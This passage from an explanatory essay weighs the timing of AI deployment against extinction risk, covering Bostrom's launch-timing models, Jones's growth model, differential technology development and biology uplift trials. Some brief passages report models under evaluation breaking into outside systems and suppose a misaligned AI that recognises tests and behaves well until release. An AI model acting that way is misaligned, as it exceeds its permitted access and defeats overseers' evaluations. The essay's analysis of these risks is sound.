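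Pilots often miss rare harms. If the tool seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 patients has only about a 10% chance of including a case. With 30,000 patients the chance is about 95%, though someone would still have to realise that the tool had caused the injury. A staged release can reach that many patients before it affects most of the country.

Some harms appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. Clinicians' loss of skill might become obvious only after a large group of them had relied on the tool for years, so neither a long pilot in one clinic nor a quick national launch would reveal it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a setting that allows for such harms, where a government supervises a company that may know more than the government and may care too little about harm to others. They prove that the government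 gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

The company may still go slower than the cap allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that this doesn't harm society, because a company with such a strong interest in expanding holds back only when it is worth waiting for more information. The government also never has a reason to abandon the cap later, so the company can't gain by betting that it will. The proof assumes that the government can enforce the cap, which may be unrealistic if the company can move to another country.

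Stopping conditions work on a smaller scale. Before the first clinic starts, the foundation could agree to halt expansion if antibiotic prescriptions rise by more than 10% compared with similar clinics without the tool. Agreeing on this is easier before anyone's job or reputation depends on the programme, and someone outside the programme should count the prescriptions. A strict limit will sometimes end a good programme because of a chance fluctuation, while a loose one may let serious harm continue.

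What the foundation learns can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when to do AI safety research, assuming that knowledge about one model loses some of its value as models become more capable. In its analysis, postponing the research is worthwhile only if stronger models make it more productive and the early knowledge would have lost value. Similarly, the clinics would need to repeat the most important checks whenever the supplier replaces the model behind the tool. Testing can also be dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into outside organisations' systems.

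A pilot would teach the foundation little about whether the clinics draw investment into frontier AI. A few clinics are unlikely to attract investors' attention, and by the time a national programme did, it would be too late to get the money back. Economists could study how investors responded to earlier successes in medical AI, and the foundation could pay for that research while the pilot runs. If nobody can design a study that would be appreciably more accurate than a coin toss, waiting is worth 40 lives and acting now is worth 50, so the foundation should decide on the evidence it has.

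## How much risk does the cost of delaying advanced AI justify?

In the clinic example, a year's delay leads to ten deaths. Delaying advanced AI by a year could lead to millions if the AI would have cured diseases that kill people now. People who want to speed up frontier AI often appeal to these deaths, while people who want to slow it down point to the chance that it will kill everyone. To compare the deaths from delay with the risk of extinction, we first have to decide whose lives count.

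### Everyone who might ever live

Humanity may one day settle other stars, and *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts by estimating how many lives are lost if that is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each supported 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. Each century of delay would therefore lose about 10^23 lives, or more than 10 trillion per second.

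Even so, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. Suppose humanity could use the stars for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that time, and lowering the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point would gain the same amount in expectation. On these numbers, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

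The argument assumes that a life which might never begin counts as much as one already under way, and that a happy life in a million years is worth as much as one today. It also leaves out other dangers that humanity would face while it waited. Suppose these have a 0.1% chance each year of causing extinction. Suppose also that launching advanced AI today would carry a 20% risk, and that safety research cuts this risk by a twentieth every year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, far more than the 0.1 points it adds from other dangers. The yearly reduction and the added risk balance after about 46 years, when the risk from AI is about 1.9%. So someone who counts all future lives would wait for decades and then launch.

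### Only people alive now

On a **person-affecting view**, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction is then bad because it harms the people it kills. Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who holds this view should care more about speed, because people alive today can benefit from a technology only if it arrives before they die.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much risk is worth accepting to avoid delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching.

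1. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73 years) minus the median age (a little over 30).
2. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate, people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years on average.
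3. The launch kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, so life expectancy with a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

The limit on acceptable risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, rather than to 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%. If it added only two years, the limit would be about 5%.

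Bostrom's general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

highest risk worth taking = 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, while *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the values of a year of life before and after. Remaining life expectancy is 1 divided by the death rate, so *m*₀ is 1/40 when people can expect to live 40 more years. If a successful launch raised that to 60 years, the limit would be 33% with no change in the quality of life and 67% with each year twice as good.

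### Waiting for safer AI

Hardly anyone has to choose between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom's next model allows for a delay during which safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is now *p* and falls at a yearly rate *r*. Waiting a little longer has three effects:

- It raises the chance of a successful launch, at a rate of *r* × *p* a year.
- Some people die before they can benefit, which costs *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) a year, since they would have benefited only if the launch succeeded.
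- People who live through the delay enjoy that time. A year is a small fraction of 1,400 years, and this fraction equals *m*₁.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when *r* × *p* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives the level of risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

The table shows what this implies for three starting risks and four rates of safety progress.

| | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
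|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch once the risk is below | 69% | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | none | none | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Best delay if it starts at 50% | none | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Best delay if it starts at 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

When the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is longest if research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 5% a year, someone who counts only people alive now should launch immediately, while someone who counts all future lives would wait 46 years.

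But the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, whatever their age, which would be 200 million of the 8 billion people alive. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The model's average remaining lifetime is right only because too many people die early and too few die late. If we use 0.8% for the first year and keep safety progress at 5%, an immediate launch is best only when the risk is below about 12%, not 32%.

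### Valuing the distant future less

The 97% limit also assumes that a person values a year of life in 3000 as much as one next year. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes the extra centuries count for very little. Forty years of life expectancy are then worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

Discounting also lengthens the best delay, because an impatient person has less reason to risk death for a longer life. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the delay increases from 8.8 to 15.3 years. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, discounting shortens the delay from 8.5 years to 5.7, because an impatient person has more reason to want that better life soon.

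A better life after launch raises the acceptable risk only up to a limit. With a 3% discount rate and 5% safety progress, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above about 52%, however good life would be afterwards. Once the benefits are large enough, the chance of surviving to receive them matters most, and waiting improves that chance.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom thinks safety research will probably progress unevenly. Before anyone can build a superintelligent system, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their research. He expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of somewhat slower gains, and then diminishing returns.

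A year of waiting is therefore worth more at some stages than at others. Suppose the risk is 20%. In Bostrom's model, launching immediately gives people 1,120 years of life on average. If a year of research before the system exists cuts the risk by a twentieth, to 19%, waiting that year lowers the average to 1,107. If a year of research on the finished system halves the risk, waiting raises the average to 1,230.

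Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build the system and then be ready to pause before they deploy it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, speeding up the earlier stage is also best because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

This advice depends on whether the burst of progress happens and whether developers could stop at that point. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developers are at most a few months apart, so a company that paused alone would soon lose its lead. If nobody can arrange the pause, moving quickly to that point just means that advanced AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

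He also considers safety tests. Suppose developers think the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%, and that a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. One pass lowers the average to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. Developers should therefore decide in advance how they will respond to the results, rather than fix a launch date. A pilot has option value for the same reason. The calculation assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail, but a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) might recognise a test and behave well until its release.

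### Who and what the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's paper alarmed the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that the paper leaves out future generations, which is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism. Bostrom has replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out what each part implies separately. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in distant millennia.

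That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but even a limited concern for the future changes the results a lot. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people now alive do best with a launch after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%.

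Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up an easy way to deflect criticism. Readers may take the paper as a case for rushing ahead, but Bostrom can answer objections by saying that he only explored one moral view. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But he also offers a slogan as a practical summary, and busy policymakers are more likely to remember that than the disclaimer.

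Other critics object to how the model accounts for the distribution of harm. Bostrom notes that the risk *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, but it would leave 240 million survivors who could have children and carry on human culture. This gives anyone who cares at all about the future a reason to think the gamble is even worse.

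Bostrom answers that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the point below which a launch raises average life expectancy, and his later models add some of what it omits. He also thinks that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected numbers match. Some people also care about how equal the results are, as well as how equal the chances were. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they don't show that the gamble is acceptable.

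The best launch date also differs from person to person. If we apply Bostrom's formula to individuals and assume 5% safety progress, someone with 10 years left does best with an immediate launch if the risk is below about 66%. For a child with 70 years left, the limit is about 21%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, makes the best date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposite view, that living past about 70 adds little to a life. People may think so because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which the imagined medicine would cure.

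People want things besides more years for themselves. Häggström expects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some caution by assuming that each added year is worth less than the one before. But in his main version of this assumption, if we ignore discounting, a person with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying now and living another 102 years, which many people would surely decline.

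Bostrom thinks that concern for others roughly balances out, because a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might want an earlier one for hers. This leaves out people who don't want the world to end, regardless of who is alive at the time, and people who don't want to live for centuries. It also leaves out consent. A company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, unlike a patient, who decides only about their own surgery. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority.

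Finally, the model assumes that superintelligence would bring the medical gains and that nothing else will. The first assumption matters less than one might expect. If there is only a 1% chance that a successful launch extends life to 1,400 years, and people otherwise still have 40, life expectancy after a successful launch is 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years, which would still justify a risk of up to 25%. But we should be suspicious of a model in which a 1% chance of something nobody has ever seen justifies a one-in-four chance of killing everyone.

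The second assumption matters more. If researchers found a treatment for ageing without superintelligence, people could wait much longer for a safe launch. Bostrom accepts this, and suggests that if everyone expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, a launch 50 years from now might be best. However, he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is. Someone who thinks it fairly likely, perhaps with help from narrower medical AI, should put much less trust in the short delays in the table.

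### Income or longer life

Economists have approached the same question by asking how much extra income could justify a risk of extinction. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In the 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, he supposes, purely for illustration, that AI raises everyone's income by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity.

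Americans behave as if a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction therefore costs each person the equivalent of 6% of their yearly consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain, so they should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the cost would be 12%, so they should stop at once.

As people get richer, money matters less to them compared with staying alive. The AI is no longer worth using once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, but how soon this happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, they should stop using the same AI after four and a half years, when they are 57%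 richer and have run a 4% risk.

Jones then asks how high a one-time risk could be before people should refuse it. In some versions, the AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Value of each doubling of income | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
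| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite income justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much good money can do. Longer life justifies a far larger risk because, as Jones explains, lower mortality and extinction risk are measured in the same units, so a gain in one can directly offset a loss in the other.

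Jones's and Bostrom's methods largely agree, although Jones's limits of 25% to 30% are much more cautious than Bostrom's 97%. With Jones's lifespans and discount rate, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of 25%. The difference comes mainly from assumptions about how much longer people would live and how much they discount the future, which neither model can determine.

Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises incomes, but raises it above 90% if AI also lengthens lives. The second result seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. In Jones's model, however, society either takes the gamble or does without the longer lives forever, so refusing harms every later generation. If people could get the same benefits after 30 years of safety research, refusing now would harm only those who died in the meantime. Jones acknowledges that it may be best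 to wait until nobody can lower the risk any further, and to apply his calculation only then.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include the option to pause. The original code sometimes missed the best answer. According to an August 2025 correction, pausing is best for some of the values considered.

### The dispute over "an extra year or two"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing frontier AI enough to gain "an extra year or two". Earlier that year Häggström had criticised Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for treating pressing ahead as the only option, though he thought it described the dangers of AI frankly. He also thought Amodei had dismissed theoretical arguments for catastrophe too easily by saying that AI systems are messy and hard to predict, since unpredictability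 is no reason to expect them to be safe.

Even if we count only people alive now, a short delay can be worthwhile if it reduces extinction risk slightly. About 62 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would lose at most that many lives, and only if superintelligence would end all deaths at once. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points, and a two-year delay if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.6. If the risk is 20%, a year of research would need to remove only a twenty-fifth of it. If the risk is 1%, the research would have to remove most of it, which is unlikely in one year. So people who agree on how many lives a short pause could lose may still disagree about whether to pause, because they disagree about how dangerous the AI is.

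Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, claims that stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much. This is plausible if future generations count, because people can end a pause but can't reverse extinction. It is less clear if only people now alive count. In the case where Bostrom's model gives a best delay of 8.8 years, people can expect to live for 774 years. Launching today, 8.8 years too early, would take away 74 of those years. Launching 8.8 years too late would take away 41, so launching too early is worse, but not by a huge margin.

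Grace's claim also depends on the pause ending. If it became permanent, people in the model would have only their original 40 years, which is far worse than either mistake. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's future as an existential risk, so even someone who cares mostly about future generations should worry about a permanent pause. The likelihood of one depends on politics, and neither of his models can be used to estimate it.

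Bostrom lists many other ways in which a pause could backfire:

- If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good.
- Development may move to secret projects, armed forces or countries that care less about safety.
- Computer chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous leap once the pause ends.
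- A government strong enough to enforce the pause may use that power for other purposes.

All of these are possible, but Bostrom doesn't say how likely they are. He notes that a campaign for a pause could also do good even if it failed, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

Some people in this dispute also have money at stake. Anthropic earns its income from frontier models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales, but it could also protect the company's position if competitors had to slow down too. Häggström suspects that ambition and glory influence Amodei more than profit does. On the other side, Marc Andreessen, who argues against slowing AI down, invests in AI companies.

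The dangers on Bostrom's list also depend on who pauses. A company that uses its lead for extra safety work needs no new authority to enforce the pause, but the pause ends when a competitor catches up, which may take only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but it might exempt the armed forces or outlive its purpose. An international ban could close those gaps, but only with strict enforcement, which would also make it harder to end. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. A fixed period of a year or two would limit the harm from delay and make a permanent ban less likely, provided that both governments ended it on schedule.

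## Can useful applications of AI be sped up without speeding up the dangerous ones?

People who disagree about when superintelligence should arrive could still agree to fund the clinics, as long as the clinics don't make it arrive sooner. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed **differential technological development**, which means speeding up protective or low-risk technologies relative to dangerous ones. The order in which technologies arrive also matters. For example, a vaccine is worth much more before an epidemic than after it. This approach therefore doesn't require anyone to stop a dangerous technology forever.

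Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential technology development* (2022) as a principle for governments, companies and charities. They suggest that it may help to delay technologies that increase risk and to advance those that reduce it, which they divide into three groups:

- **Defensive technologies** limit the damage that another technology can do. Air filters, for example, would slow the spread of an engineered virus.
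- **Safety technologies** make a risky technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor.
- **Substitutes** provide similar benefits at lower risk. Low-emission energy can replace coal, for instance.

To apply the principle, people have to foresee which technologies are dangerous and be able to change when those technologies arrive. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible, as do Sandbrink et al. (2024) in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, which gives the principle a new name. But people can still make serious mistakes. In 1930, CFCs would have looked like an ideal low-risk substitute for poisonous refrigerants, but they turned out to damage the ozone layer.

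### Defensive acceleration and Forethought's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called **defensive acceleration**, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay. The essay was a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto, according to Fortune (2023). In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin recommends technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving central authorities more power, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases and cleaning indoor air. He argues that where attack is easier, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then keeping power permanently.

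Buterin thinks the strongest objection to relying on defences is that there may not be time to build them. If superintelligence were fifty years away, people could build the defences first. If it is only about six years away, they may also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. To do that, Buterin would start by making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that isn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. They could require industrial AI chips to stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week.

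In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes speeding up AI tools that could lower existential risk. Some would help people foresee dangers, such as tools for forecasting and fact-checking. Others would help rivals negotiate and verify compliance with treaties. A third group would address particular risks, for example by automating AI safety research or detecting new epidemics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also recommends tools for collective decisions, because AI could speed up technology without speeding up human decision-making; at ten times the historical pace, for example, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

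Forethought expects that a funder could bring the most profitable tools forward by only a few weeks or months, since companies will build them anyway. Neglected tools might arrive many months or even years sooner. Even a small speed-up can matter if it means a defence is ready before the danger arrives.

Suppose a new AI model would let amateurs make a dangerous virus, and a screening system that would stop them is due six months later. If the risk of an attack without screening is 2% a year, the six-month gap carries a risk of about 1%. A project that brings the screening forward by four months cuts this to about 0.33%. If the project also brings the model forward by one month, the gap is three months and the risk is 0.5%. The project still reduces the risk of an attack, but any other dangers from the model also arrive a month sooner.

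Forethought acknowledges that some of these tools could do harm. Better coordination could help a small group seize power, and tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion.

In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) consider whether their proposal to speed up useful AI applications would also speed up AI in general. They think a negotiation tool could do so only by creating excitement that attracts investment. It could also slow AI down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and they expect the net effect to be very small. Automating research in one field could have a larger effect, because the methods might help automate research in others. They would weigh this effect against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

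That is the right comparison, but they don't quantify "very small". Even a very small effect on something as important as frontier AI could cause many deaths.

### Revenue and the demand for chips

If the clinics pay to use a general-purpose model, the company that makes it may spend some of the money on chips and training its next model. Suppose the foundation pays the company $5 million in a year when the industry spends $500 billion on AI development (both figures are invented). The payment is 0.001% of the total, so if progress is proportional to spending, frontier AI would arrive about five minutes sooner.

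Even five minutes can matter. Suppose a year of extra safety research would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. Losing five minutes of that research would then raise the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a point, which is 800 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Superintelligence that ended all deaths would save about 620 people by arriving five minutes sooner. The payment would therefore cause a net loss of at least 180 lives, more than the 100 that the clinics save. If a year of research would lower the risk by only half a point, the extra risk would be 400 expected deaths, and the payment could save up to 220 lives overall.

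A funder can't dismiss this route just because the programme is a tiny part of the industry. Whether the payment does good or harm depends on the same disputed estimates as a pause in frontier AI.

The assumption that progress is proportional to spending is crude. Extra money may produce less progress than this if companies can't get enough chips or electricity, or more if investors respond to rising revenue by putting in several dollars for each dollar of sales. The calculation also applies to anyone who pays for AI. About 20,000 people with $20-a-month subscriptions together spend as much as the foundation. One could conclude either that they should cancel or that the link between spending and speed is weaker than the calculation assumes.

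The foundation could also avoid most of the payment by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The clinics would still need some computing power, but they would pay frontier companies much less.

### Would others do it anyway?

People who work on risky technology often say that if they stopped, someone else would take their place. This may be true, but it doesn't make a harmful project good if others would also produce the benefits.

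Suppose a programme that nobody else would run saves 100 lives but raises the probability of the large harm by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 200 lives. The net effect is a loss of 100 lives. If there is a 90% chance that another donor would run an identical programme, the foundation's money has only a tenth of the expected effect, good and bad, so the net loss shrinks to 10 lives but does not become a gain.

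The argument can change the answer when others would replace one part of the programme but not the other.

| Chance that others would provide the benefit | Chance that others would cause the harm | Net effect of the foundation's money, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −100 |
| 90% | 90% | −10 |
| 10% | 80% | +50 |
| 80% | 10% | −160 |

Clinics without doctors have little money, so companies may not serve them unless a donor pays. But investors in frontier AI may not need encouragement from a health programme. If both are true, the third row fits best, and the foundation has a good case for going ahead. A product that companies already want to build could be closer to the fourth row if the funder also contributes something unusual to frontier AI.

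Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt likewise recommend tools that the market neglects. They add that a funder can make a difference even where companies would eventually do the work, because the market might take a year or two to catch up. By the same reasoning, bringing a harm forward by a year may matter even if it would have happened anyway.

### Methods and data

A project can also produce methods and data that help developers improve general-purpose models. Forethought recommends collecting specialised data and designing tests of how well AI performs particular tasks. It also suggests recording researchers' working notes so that future models can learn from them. These are sensible ways to improve a useful tool, but some could improve other systems too. For instance, notes on how scientists design experiments might help train a model to do safety research or build more powerful AI.

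A single funder can account for a larger share of spending on datasets and tests than of the industry's revenue. A good dataset might cost $1 million to make, but once it is public, every developer can copy it. It makes less difference if developers could easily get something similar elsewhere. Forethought notes that a good test also tends to speed up progress on whatever it measures, partly because developers compete to do well on it.

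The notes from a clinic visit are probably less of a concern. A model trained on them might learn more about treating malaria, but it would learn little about breaking into computers or designing the next model. The foundation can forbid the supplier to train general-purpose models on the notes, which it may want to do for privacy anyway. It should be more careful about funding tools that automate research.

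### Scientific tools with harmful uses

AI that helps biologists study viruses could also help someone make a dangerous one. Researchers have tried to measure this help directly by testing how much AI improves people's performance, an effect they call **uplift**. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that such studies increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing frontier AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google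 and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no evidence that AI helped, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

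Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, and people with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

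Experts and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger effect, predicting that 27% of people would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), which tests AI systems, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

Tests done on a computer show much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

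Laboratory work depends on practical skill, which probably explains part of the difference. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't spot. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

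Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and people may have become better at using them. According to METR, companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. Their participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial can't show whether a novice could carry out a whole project alone.

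As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. Anthropic's system card for one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a written exercise in which biologists with doctorates planned a biological attack. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the judges found no plan fully workable. This is a reason to worry about experts, but it doesn't show whether novices would now do better in a laboratory. The METR post recommends large trials about every six months. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, so a foundation worried about this route could pay for the next one.

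Greater skill among novices matters only if it leads to more attacks or accidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. Doubling that chance would cause 100 more deaths in expectation, which is as many lives as the clinics save. But this would cancel out the clinics' benefit only if they caused the entire increase, and they cause almost none of it if they use a model that anyone can already buy.

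A funder who pays for a specialised biology model could have a much larger share in speeding up dangerous applications. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a fairly small model trained on detailed biological data can design toxins or new viruses that infect bacteria. Such models don't require the enormous budgets of frontier AI, so one grant might determine whether a model gets built. For the same reason, other people could build one without the grant.

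### Political support for fewer limits

A successful health programme could make AI regulation less popular. Andreessen already opposes slowing AI because of the lives it could save, and working clinics would give him real patients to cite. The foundation's influence depends more on how famous the programme becomes than on how much it spends. AI companies can already cite many other uses, so one more success may change few votes. But a well-known charity might persuade people who distrust the companies.

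The effect could also go the other way. Patients who depend on AI may want stricter checks, and a programme that failed badly could turn the public against the whole industry. A health ministry that learns to test a diagnostic tool may also become better at regulating other AI.

Politicians can support the clinics and still limit frontier AI. As Buterin explains, California's SB-1047 bill would have required safety testing only for the most powerful models, such as those that cost over $100 million to train. He thinks training cost is already a poor way to identify them, because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a very capable model for $6 million. A better definition could still leave the clinics unaffected. If the foundation publicly supported such limits, lobbyists would find it harder to use the clinics as an argument against them.

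### Routes that lower the risk

The clinics may draw some engineers away from frontier AI, but this slows it down very little if frontier companies can easily hire replacements.

Useful applications can also defend people directly. Clinics could notice an epidemic early, and could also report unusual illnesses to a system that compares cases across the country. The foundation might get more of this benefit by paying for such a system as part of the programme than by hoping the diagnostic tool will lead to one.

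AI companies also spend some of their revenue on defensive work. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, described in *Silicon meets DNA*, has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant to speed up medical research and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. We don't know whether the companies would have spent less on the lab if they had earned less, so it would be a mistake to credit every customer with a share of that spending. But a funder who counts the frontier models paid for by revenue should also count any additional safety work it pays for.

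### Can the two be separated?

Speeding up useful applications is least likely to speed up dangerous ones when a project brings existing AI to more people, because little of that work would help anyone train a frontier model. Clinics, for example, may need a reliable connection to patient records, staff training and a version that works in local languages more than they need a more capable model. Forethought's suggestions for speeding up useful AI include improving interfaces and addressing other barriers to adoption.

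Some medical tools don't use general-purpose models. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* describes a system from Imperial College London that reads recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In tests on recordings from roughly 67,000 American patients, it flagged signs of weak pumping and valve disease. Better versions could find more heart disease without becoming better at hacking or virology.

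But specialised AI can also be dangerous, even if it has little to do with frontier AI. The same article reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on DNA to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people, and similar ones might one day treat infections that are hard to cure, but someone might adapt the method to more dangerous viruses.

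The case against separation is that general-purpose models tend to improve in many fields at once. The METR post notes that many of the models' test scores seem to be highly correlated across fields. A company that trains a model to reason better about a patient's symptoms may also make it better at solving problems in virology. Useful applications can also help advance the models themselves. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that an application built on one generation of AI can become part of the foundation for the next.

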